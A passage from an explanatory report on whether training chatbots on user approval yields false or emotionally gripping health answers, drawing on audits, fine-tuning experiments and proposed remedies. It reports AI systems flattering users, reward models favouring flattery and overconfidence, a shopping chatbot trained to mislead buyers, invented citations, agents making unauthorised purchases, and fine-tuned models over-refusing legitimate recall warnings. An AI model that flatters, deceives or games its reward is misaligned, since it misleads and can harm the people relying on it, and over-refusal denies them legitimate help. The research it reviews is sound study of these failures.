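The cold control makes this explanation less likely. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact lost in the warm rewrite would usually be missing from the cold answers too. Yet the cold models did not become much less accurate, and Llama-70b improved. Vague or evasive phrases are harder to rule out as a cause, because GPT-4o may have removed them along with the warmth.

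Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on approval may have taught the models to put warmth before correctness. If so, fine-tuning them for warmth may have strengthened a habit they had already learned from raters. One could test this by using the same warm examples to fine-tune a model that had no preference-based training. If its accuracy fell just as much, training on approval would not be needed to explain the effect. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran this test.

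### From warmth to approval

Warmth would be a reason to think that training on user approval rewards falsehoods only if that training made models warmer and the added warmth made them less accurate. These experiments concern only the second step. The evidence on the first is mixed. People seem to value empathy in some settings, but they didn't rate a friendly manner higher in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

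As with the gripping answers in the earlier invented example, the second step depends on whether a model's warm answers are more often false than its plain ones before the training. The experiments with instructions come closest to measuring this, because they compare warm and plain answers from the same model. They suggest that the link depends on both the model and the subject. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the friendly instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 22 points on medical reasoning but did not lower it on trivia. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 11 points on trivia and very little on medical questions. Some of the loss on trivia may have come from correct answers in different words, because the test accepted only exact matches. For Llama-70b, the instruction raised accuracy on plain questions. But a reward model would pick out answers that happen to be warm, and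 a model may behave differently when it is told to be warm.

Shi and colleagues also carried out one small training run with an actual reward. The reward came mainly from a language model that scored the empathy of answers written by Qwen2.5-7B. The run also penalised very long answers and gave a smaller reward for quality, which included the judge's impression of accuracy but no check against the facts. Empathy in mental-health answers rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Accuracy on trivia fell from 35 to 29 per cent, and the score for sticking to beliefs under pressure fell from 26 to 20 per cent. But accuracy rose by 2 points on medical exam questions and fell by only 1 point on medical reasoning.

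This experiment is closer to training on user approval than fine-tuning on examples is, because the model had to learn by trial and error which answers the judge rated highly. But it was a single run with one small model, and no person gave the ratings. Accuracy fell modestly, mainly on general knowledge, so the result gives little support to the claim that rewarding empathy makes health answers false.

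All five models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's chatbots. A newer model may know more and be better at giving bad news kindly. When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, it said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The announcement gave no figures and did not mention accuracy. The change was also slight, adding touches such as "Good question" rather than making the model talk like the user's closest friend.

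## What audits of health chatbots show, and what they cannot

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained or instructed the models themselves. In an audit, researchers test chatbots that the public already uses by putting a set of questions to each one, saving the answers and asking experts to grade them. Audits are the most direct way to find out how often chatbots' health answers are wrong, but they are poorly suited to explaining the errors.

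Auditors have found faults in from a tenth to nearly all of the answers they collected, depending on the questions and on what they counted as a fault. The faulty answers were usually worded confidently, but there is little evidence that they were vivid or moving. At least some of the faults had causes unrelated to user approval.

### Half the answers, to questions written to mislead

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute for Biomedical Innovation and colleagues put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their widely reported audit appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. One question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes there are benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). The researchers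 wrote such prompts deliberately to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* that two experts in each subject graded the answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They considered accuracy, completeness, and whether the answer gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. An answer could therefore be problematic without containing a false statement, so the share of problematic answers doesn't measure how often the chatbots made false statements.

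The experts found 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, including 19.6 per cent that were highly problematic. The result depended heavily on the type of question. Closed questions called for a set response, often with one correct answer, while open questions usually called for a list. The published counts give these shares:

| | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
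| Closed questions | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Open questions | 41% | 27% | 32% |

A list is more likely to include bad advice than a single answer is. If each item had a 5 per cent chance of being bad advice, a list of ten would contain at least one bad item about 40 per cent of the time. Open questions can also include an assumption that a chatbot has to reject to answer well, as the question about raw milk does.

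ScienceAlert points out that most real health questions are open-ended, so the 7 per cent figure for closed questions probably understates the everyday risk. But most people are not trying to elicit problematic answers, and Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial prompts may have overstated how common such answers are.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of answers were problematic, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. If the most frightening subjects drew the most false answers, we would expect the reverse. But this isn't strong evidence against the claim that training on approval rewards gripping falsehoods, because cancer and vaccines also have large, well-organised bodies of research for a model to learn from, while websites often contradict one another about supplements.

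Differences between the chatbots were smaller. ScienceAlert reports that 58 per cent of Grok's answers were problematic, against 52 per cent of ChatGPT's and 50 per cent of Meta AI's. BMJ Group gives the 58 per cent as Grok's share of *highly* problematic answers. If that were right, Grok alone would have produced 29 of the audit's 49 highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots.

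### How the faulty answers sounded

Tiller and colleagues commented on only one trait of a gripping answer, confidence. They found that the chatbots consistently answered with certainty and few caveats. In 250 attempts, the chatbots refused to answer only twice. Both refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot to admit not knowing something or to question the question.

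If nearly all the answers were confident, then the good ones were too, so a reader can't use a chatbot's tone to tell sound advice from unsound, which is a failure of calibration. The finding doesn't show that the false answers were more confident than the true ones, or that training had favoured them for their confidence.

Another audit gives a clearer example of unjustified confidence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 medical cases, revealing the details of each case in stages. The models were wrong 80 per cent of the time when they had little information about the patient, but did well once they had more. The researchers concluded that models "collapse prematurely into single answers" where doctors would keep several possibilities open. Reward models could encourage this if they penalise "I'm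 not entirely sure", as those tested by Fein and colleagues did. Training on exam questions with one right answer could also encourage it, because a model gains nothing by staying undecided.

The answers about cancer treatment in Tiller's audit had a different fault, which Tiller and colleagues call false balance. The researchers asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, a question very close to the one about the father's tumour and the cleanse. According to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*, the answers included a warning that such therapies lack proof, but still presented acupuncture, herbal remedies and diets said to fight cancer as options on a par with chemotherapy. Grok similarly presented the scientific consensus on COVID-19 vaccines as a debate.

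False balance could seriously harm someone looking for a reason to avoid chemotherapy. But it is very different from the fuel-and-fire answer, which makes one bold promise. An answer that presents both sides as reasonable is closer to the vague answers that reward models overvalued in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. It may win approval because it offends nobody, although Tiller and colleagues did not test that.

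All the chatbots' readability scores were also in the "difficult" range, at about the level of a college graduate. Difficult text can still impress people, and Tiller thinks that an authoritative answer gains "false credibility", but such text is unlikely to be vivid.

Reviews of other subjects describe similarly undramatic faults. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information* reports that overtly dangerous recommendations were uncommon in research on orthodontic advice. It instead raises concerns about indirect harm from missing warnings, oversimplification and confident phrasing without proper qualifications.

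Few auditors score emotional tone. One exception is *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, an audit of five chatbots' answers about recurrent mouth ulcers. Reviewers rated each of the 150 answers for empathy, accuracy and safety, and their empathy ratings agreed closely with one another. They judged 16 answers potentially unsafe. One could test the charge by checking whether those 16 scored higher for empathy than the rest, but so few unsafe answers would give only a rough indication, and empathy ratings don't measure how vivid an answer is.

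### Whether newer models make fewer mistakes

Tiller and colleagues collected their answers 22 months ago, and developers have since replaced the models. Even a recently published audit may test old models. In June 2026, Weaver's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* reported on an audit from Pennsylvania State University. The models answered everyday health questions with nearly 76 per cent accuracy, according to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. Yesil's *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (2026) lists them as ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-8B, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. They did better on obstetrics and on ear, nose and throat problems than on internal medicine, neurology and dermatology.

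*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots, including models from 2026, on 11 questions each about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2 per cent) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, but none contained potentially harmful advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot each gave four of the eight, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none.

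A perfect score on 11 questions is encouraging but not conclusive. A chatbot that makes mistakes in one in five answers would still answer all 11 without a mistake about 9 per cent of the time.

The auditors asked different questions and counted different things, so we can't conclude from these figures that error rates have fallen from about a half to about a fifth. Another audit from 2026, *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, shows how much the definition of an error matters. It examined 90 answers about sedation and counted even overgeneralised or incomplete statements as minor errors.

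| Questions | What counted as a fault | Answers with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Topics prone to misinformation | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% |
| Wrist injury | Any inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% |
| Wrist injury | Potentially harmful advice | 0% |
| Mouth ulcers | Potentially unsafe | 10.7% |
| Sedation | Any error, including overgeneralisation | 95.6% |
| Sedation | Major, clinically misleading error | 0% |

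On sedation alone, then, the error rate could be 95.6 per cent or zero.

The closest thing to a comparison over time comes from two audits that measured the share of unsafe answers. In an earlier audit by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share ranged from 5 per cent for Claude to 13 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. In the audit on mouth ulcers, published in September 2026, it ranged from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent. These figures show no sign of a fall, but the subjects and the reviewers' standards differed, which could easily hide a real improvement. Measuring progress properly would require putting the same questions to old and new models and having the same experts mark the answers without knowing which model gave them.

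Chatbots still invent references. In Tiller's audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts, according to The New Daily (2026). In the later audit on rosacea, a skin condition, between 18.2 and 50 per cent of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10 and 58.3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions. An invented citation makes an answer look better supported than it is, and judge models tend to reward that kind of specific detail, according to *OffsetBias*. But a model that has only learned to predict text can also produce a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist, so invented references alone don't show that training on user approval is the cause.

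### A dangerous answer with nothing gripping about it

Some of the most harmful advice isn't emotional. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to give up chloride, one of its two components. ChatGPT named bromide as a substitute, and he ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months.

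He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

The advice was a dry chemical fact applied in the wrong context. Bromide can replace chloride in some industrial uses, but not in food. A vivid or comforting answer would have added little, because the man didn't need much persuading. He had studied nutrition at college, had already decided to give up chloride, and wanted a replacement.

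Training on approval may still have contributed to the bromide case. People may prefer an answer that gives them what they came for to one that asks why they want it, so a chatbot trained on their ratings could learn to name a substitute without asking what it is for. The man would also have had no reason to rate the answer badly until the bromide had made him ill. But a model with no training on approval could make the same mistake by repeating what chemistry texts say about bromide. And if approval did contribute, it rewarded a convenient answer rather than an emotionally gripping one.

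In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, along with five common health questions. None repeated the error, and Illingworth found that the main problem was what the answers left out. This result is encouraging but limited, because the bromide case is famous and developers may have fixed that mistake without fixing others like it.

Chatbots can also do harm by being too calm. In a study described by Riddle, chatbots treated 52 per cent of emergencies as less serious than they were. Advice to wait and see isn't vivid, but it may comfort someone who hopes that nothing is wrong. If raters reward that comfort, training on approval could make such mistakes more common. Testing this would require checking whether the model underestimated emergencies just as often before that training.

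### Falsehoods that come from the sources

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a falsehood while composing its answer. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University studied this by putting 540 queries about stem cells to six chatbots, using locations in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The researchers asked, for example, whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy, and traced the 5,025 links in the answers. According to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), 23.4 per cent of the links led to businesses that sell treatments. Nearly half led to research institutions, but only 3.7 per cent led to governments and other public institutions.

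Clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments often exaggerate the benefits, play down the risks and borrow the language of research. About 17 per cent of the commercial links led to clinics that offered a behavioural therapy for autism but not stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in search results. A chatbot can then present them as authorities on a treatment they don't provide.

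This is a rival explanation for false health answers that doesn't involve approval, and it can account even for emotionally gripping ones. Parents of an autistic child may be desperate for help, and a clinic has a strong incentive to write the most hopeful page it can. A chatbot that summarised the page faithfully would repeat the false claim and its hopeful tone, whatever kind of answer its reward model scored highly.

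However, Snyder and colleagues counted where the links led, and a link to a clinic doesn't make an answer false. A chatbot could cite a clinic's page to warn against it. The differences between chatbots also suggest that commercial sources are only part of the explanation. Such businesses made up 53 per cent of the links from Meta's Llama, 28 per cent from Gemini, 24 per cent from ChatGPT, 8 per cent from DeepSeek, 4 per cent from Claude and 0.8 per cent from Grok. In Tiller's audit, Grok had the most problematic answers and Gemini had the fewest highly problematic ones. If clinics' pages were the main source of bad answers, one would expect Grok to do better than Gemini, although the two teams asked different questions, probably of different versions of the chatbots.

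Bad sources can also combine with training on approval. Sales pages could make a model's gripping answers false more often than its plain ones. In the earlier invented example, approval did harm under that condition. Training on approval might then favour answers that repeat a clinic's promises.

Another experiment shows that false sources alone can lead chatbots to repeat a falsehood. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put fabricated papers about it on the internet. The papers named a university that doesn't exist, and one line stated that the whole paper was made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that within weeks chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described their symptoms. Sore eyes are not an emotional subject, and raters could not already have favoured answers about a condition that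 had just been invented. The newspaper also describes a study in the *Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10 per cent of fabricated claims and the worst accepted more than half.

People can introduce errors by leaving out a symptom, as many did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. The model may then give advice that would be reasonable for a different, milder illness.

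### Falsehoods that come from doing as asked

Sources can't explain an error that a model makes when it already has the right information. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested for such errors using drugs that have two names, such as Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. For each of 50 drugs, the researchers asked models to write a persuasive letter announcing that the brand-name version had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

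GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrote the letter all 50 times. Llama3-8B complied 47 times. Llama3-70B refused the most requests, but only 21 of the 50.

Small changes to the prompt greatly increased refusals. When the researchers told the models that they were allowed to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, though the Llama models hardly changed. When the researchers added an instruction to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-70B refused 46. Llama3-8B also began refusing, but usually without explaining the flaw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder wouldn't be practical for ordinary use, because someone would have to know in advance which fact the model needed.

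They then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples in which larger models had handled such requests well. On cancer drugs not among the examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12 to 100 per cent, and it gave the right reason 79 per cent of the time. Llama3-8B's refusal rate rose from 30 to 99 per cent. The models also became better at rejecting similar mistakes about singers, writers and places, and their scores on ten general and biomedical tests barely changed.

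After fine-tuning, the models failed to comply with some reasonable requests, a drawback the researchers play down. Of 20 such requests, half of them based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as over-refusal, because the models explained that the request might be unrealistic, but someone trying to warn patients about a genuine recall probably would.

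The experiment is good evidence that a model can write medical falsehoods it has the knowledge to reject. Training on three hundred examples fixed most of the problem without teaching the model any pharmacology, so the fault lay in how it responded to requests. Chen and colleagues blame training that puts helpfulness ahead of logic, including RLHF. But they tested only finished models, which could equally have learned to comply from the example answers in the second stage of training, before any training on approval.

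This evidence also doesn't test the charge directly. The letters were probably gripping, but the researchers had asked for persuasive ones. The user never expressed a hope or asked whether the claim was true. The researchers also give a more realistic example, a patient who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which a chatbot could answer in one sentence by saying they are the same drug. All five models are now old, and unlike many newer ones, none of them reasoned at length before answering.

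### An audit that could test the charge

The audits do not establish cause because auditors see only the finished product. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, an audit on nerve pain in diabetes, records the products' names and query dates but does not try to infer how the developers trained or tuned the models. That was the right choice, because even a product's name can mislead. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that a company may change the model behind the name. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors*, a review, says that sycophancy "likely results" from prioritizing positive human feedback, but calls for further study of what causes chatbots' errors.

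A better audit would compare versions of one model that differ only in their training. A developer would need to save the starting model and then train three copies of it:

| Version | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Nothing yet |
| No approval | The developer's usual rewards, without any approval |
| Annotator feedback | The same rewards, plus annotators' choices |
| User feedback | The same rewards, plus thumbs-up ratings |

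Comparing the last two versions with the "no approval" version would isolate the effect of each kind of approval. If they were compared only with the starting model, accuracy gains from the other rewards could hide a loss caused by approval. Saving copies at several points during training would show whether the problem grows as the model is optimised further. Outside researchers could run this experiment on a small open model, but only the developers of the leading chatbots could run it on their own models.

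The audit's questions should come from real people, in their own words, and cover some subjects where the hopeful answer is true and some where it is false. Others should invite a frightening falsehood, such as the claim that a biopsy scatters cancer through the body. Otherwise the audit couldn't show whether a chatbot favors gripping answers or favors agreeing with the user. Doctors would write the correct answers in advance, much as they wrote the marking criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench.

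Single questions would miss some of the danger, because in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot misled only the users whose messages suggested they were susceptible. The audit therefore also needs conversations in which the user seems frightened, hopeful or calm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* describes a way to run these at scale. A language model played users with different vulnerabilities and intentions in conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. However, the model was instructed to draw out worrying replies, so an audit of everyday risk would need simulated users who behave more like ordinary patients.

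Doctors would then judge whether each answer's main claim was true, without knowing which version had written it. Other people would rate vividness, confidence and emotional tone separately, and would not have to judge the medicine. With both sets of ratings, the researchers could sort the answers into the four kinds in the example about the tumour. Here are three invented outcomes, in answers per hundred:

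| | No approval | With approval: the charge is right | With approval: only the style changed | With approval: accuracy fell in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 70 | 58 | 50 | 62 |
| True, gripping | 20 | 28 | 40 | 20 |
| False, plain | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| False, gripping | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **All false answers** | **10** | **14** | **10** | **18** |

Counting only gripping falsehoods would be misleading, because they also become more common when the model's answers are all more gripping but no less accurate. In the last column, the model is much less accurate, but the extra false answers are plainly worded, as in the bromide case. Only the second column supports the claim that training on user approval rewards emotionally gripping falsehoods.

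The researchers would need about 1,000 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false answers from 10 to 14 per cent. That is 20 times as many as Tiller's team collected from each chatbot. They could manage with somewhat fewer if they put the same questions to every version, but would need more to detect rarer and more dangerous errors.

The researchers should also run every test twice, first with web search off and then with every version given the same saved pages, including some from clinics. If the versions trained on approval made more false claims than the others only when given the clinics' pages, the training would be making them more likely to repeat a sales pitch. If they also made more false claims without the pages, the clinics could not be the whole explanation.

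## What reduces the problem, and at what cost

Developers can get judgments from people who notice falsehoods, correct the reward, or give the model rules to follow. They don't need to change the first premise, that people like gripping answers, because a vivid and kind answer does no harm if it is true. The most encouraging result came from asking people to rate a chatbot's advice after they knew how it had turned out, but the advice was about shopping. Most remedies are difficult to apply in health because they require someone or something that knows the right answer.

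### Marking schemes written by doctors

Lay readers often miss false health claims, so one way to address the second premise is to have doctors decide in advance what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test, works this way. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, and a language model decides whether the answer meets it. The score for one conversation is

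points earned, after deductions / total positive points available

and the result for the whole test is the average over all conversations. Here is an invented rubric for the son's question about the cleanse, applied to the four answers from the first section.

| Criterion | Points | True, plain | True, gripping | False, plain | False, gripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that a cleanse is known to shrink tumours | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
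| Sends the son to the oncology team | +7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Warns that the diet could weaken his father | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that he is frightened | +3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests that a cleanse can shrink the tumour | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| **Score** | | **88%** | **100%** | **−40%** | **−40%** |

The false answer gets no points for its fuel-and-fire image or its assured tone. Kindness still adds a little to its score, because the doctor who wrote this rubric gave it three points.

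However, an answer can make up for a falsehood by meeting other criteria. Suppose it meets the first three but adds that some tumours have shrunk during a cleanse. It scores 12 out of 25, or 48 per cent, while a bare "No, it won't" scores 40 per cent. *ClinConsensus* calls such scoring compensatory. Its own test, for Chinese medical models, requires an answer to reach a threshold across the criteria together.

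Because rubrics tend to favour long answers, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version about clinicians' own uses of chatbots, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. A smaller medical model described in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) averaged about 4,400 characters and lost roughly 7 points. Its developers had not limited answer length during training.

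Developers can also train on rubrics, but then they need one for every training question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a way to reduce that work by grouping similar HealthBench criteria and condensing them into 29 general ones. The process started from the criteria for interpreting health data, the theme on which leading models did worst, so the list may be less suited to questions from frightened relatives.

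General criteria also bring back the original problem. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty". To apply that criterion to the fuel-and-fire answer, the judge has to know that cleanses don't shrink tumours, a fact that only the doctor's specific criterion supplied.

### Ratings given after the outcome

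In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues also tried asking customers for a rating after showing them what they had bought. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In ordinary training, the rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Hindsight simulation instead bases the rating on what a language model predicts would follow from the customer's decision, without relying on the chatbot's claims. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by misleading the customer, so training gives it no incentive to do so.

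The evidence for the remedy comes from the same 200 people who tested the misleading version of Llama-3-8B. Half of the sessions used a version trained with hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
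| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Honesty barely lowered the chatbot's immediate approval ratings and made them more informative. Among people who used the hindsight version, those who gave higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases. The other group showed no detectable link between first ratings and purchase quality.

The benefit partly carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. After hindsight training, the model's average TrustLLM score for avoiding invented content rose from 0.44 to 0.50, and its sycophancy score improved slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667. Liang and colleagues also found better decisions in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

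The human experiment tested an easier case than medical advice. It used ten shopping scenarios with replies generated beforehand, and buyers soon learned a definite fact about their purchase. A father with cancer may die despite excellent advice, or live for years despite a cleanse, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. A developer would have to simulate many patients, and the simulator would have to predict correctly that cleanses don't work. If it reproduced the son's misconception, it would show the tumour shrinking, and raters would approve of the falsehood with more confidence than before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

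Developers could instead ask real users weeks later how things went. This would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but it would be slow and would miss many of the people harmed most. The man who replaced salt with bromide took it for three months before he went to hospital, and people who are seriously ill may not answer a survey from an app.

### A penalty for agreeing

The crudest way to address the fourth premise is to optimise less, keeping the model closer to its starting point. But this gives up the improvements from preference-based training along with the damage. Also, in some of the earlier examples, moderate optimisation produced more falsehood than strong optimisation.

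Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which lowers the reward only for answers that endorse a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

A is 1 if the user has signalled a false belief and the answer endorses it, and 0 otherwise. As before, r is the original reward and β is the optimisation pressure. m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, ordinary training doesn't make endorsement more common, and the penalty is zero.

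The earlier example of mild and reckless endorsements shows the calculation. Half of the starting model's answers endorsed the cleanse. Nine in ten of these were mild and earned 0.41 more than an honest answer, while the tenth was reckless and earned 4.60 less. With β = 1 and the reward for honest answers set at 0,

m₁ = 0.9 × 1.50 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.35 and m₀ = 1

so λ is log 1.35, or 0.30. Training without the penalty raised endorsements from 50 to 57 per cent of answers. With 0.30 subtracted from each endorsing answer, they stay at 50 per cent.

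This penalty is the smallest correction that works, meaning it keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. Training changes how often the model endorses the belief, and also which answers it favours among those that endorse it and among those that correct it. Because the penalty takes the same amount from the reward of every endorsing answer, it changes only how often the model endorses the belief, and just enough to return endorsement to its starting level. Among the endorsing answers, clear ones still gain on muddled ones exactly as they would have without the penalty. A smaller penalty would let endorsement grow, and a larger one would move the model further than necessary from the ordinarily trained one.

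This guarantee is modest, since a starting model that endorses the cleanse half the time will still do so after training. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. That keeps endorsement from rising on average, but endorsement can still rise on some questions.

They have not tested their formula in training, but they cite a 2024 study in which the general idea worked. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward, which made best-of-N sampling choose fewer sycophantic answers. Nobody has shown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference-based training than a cruder one does.

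All of this depends on recognising agreement reliably. A developer could ask a language model to judge it, train a small classifier, or fit a probe, a simple formula that detects agreement from the model's internal activity. But beliefs and endorsements are often implicit. The son only asks whether a cleanse could help, and a chatbot might reply that many families find it gives them strength, which falls between neutrality and endorsement. If the detector misses such replies, training will favour them, because they please the user without being penalised. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations and their booking chatbot began using a tactic the filter was worse at catching.

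The penalty also doesn't reduce falsehoods that nobody hoped to hear. If a chatbot tells the son that a biopsy will scatter his father's cancer, A is 0. The same formula could suppress any kind of answer, including false ones. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, raising the reward for truth from 0.5 to about 0.80 applied this correction to falsehood. But a developer who can detect falsehoods could simply reward truth.

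### Rewards for being right, and for knowing when

A developer who has the correct answers can also address the third premise by rewarding accuracy directly. But a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't encourage the model to express doubt, because a confident guess scores the same as a hesitant one.

A calibration reward changes this by including the model's stated confidence. One long-established formula, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. As a reward, it can take this form:

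reward = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the average reward for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95 per cent of the time on another.

| Stated confidence | Right 60% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.64 | 0.95 |

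The model does best in each column by stating its true chance of being right. It does worse if it bluffs on the first set or hedges needlessly on the second. Leng and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary reward models, which rewarded a high confidence score even on the worse answer.

This formula works well for exam questions but badly for an answer to a frightened relative, which may contain six claims without numbers and may mislead mainly through what it leaves out. If the son asks whether a new drug will give his father another year, nobody can mark the answer until the year is over. Even then, one patient's survival wouldn't show whether "about one in five" was the right estimate. A developer could check that estimate against clinical trials, but would have to find the relevant ones and decide whether they apply to this patient.

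Checking each claim separately also doesn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with true statements. The Decoder describes a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which flattering chatbots drew users into delusional spirals. Restricting the chatbot to true information significantly reduced the risk, as did making users aware that chatbots flatter, but neither measure eliminated it. Users who knew about the flattery were still vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts supporting what they already believed. The simulated users followed a mathematical model of belief, so the size of the effect in people is unknown, but trained chatbots did mislead with true statements in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment.

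### Written rules and instructions

A written specification can include a rule that puts honesty before pleasing the user. OpenAI taught GPT-6 Astra its Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples, and also trained it on concrete problems such as responding to signs of mental health difficulties.

A written rule addresses several premises at once, because it doesn't depend on what raters like or notice. Its weakness is enforcement. OpenAI already had a specification when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a language model judges whether answers follow the rules, its biases also affect the judgments, including the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in LLM judges.

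Instructions in the prompt are the easiest remedy, and a developer can change them quickly, as OpenAI did in the first hours of the GPT-4o episode. When Shi and colleagues instructed a small model to put accuracy first, both its accuracy and its empathy improved. OpenAI's apps include a standing instruction meant to stop models from misrepresenting their work.

Instructions seem to help most when training has left the problem unsolved. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8 per cent of tests. Giving it a written policy on when to ask for approval cut the rate to 8.0 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.4 per cent without the policy and 3.0 per cent with it. However, these failures are quite different from telling someone a comforting falsehood.

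### Scores of the models of late 2026

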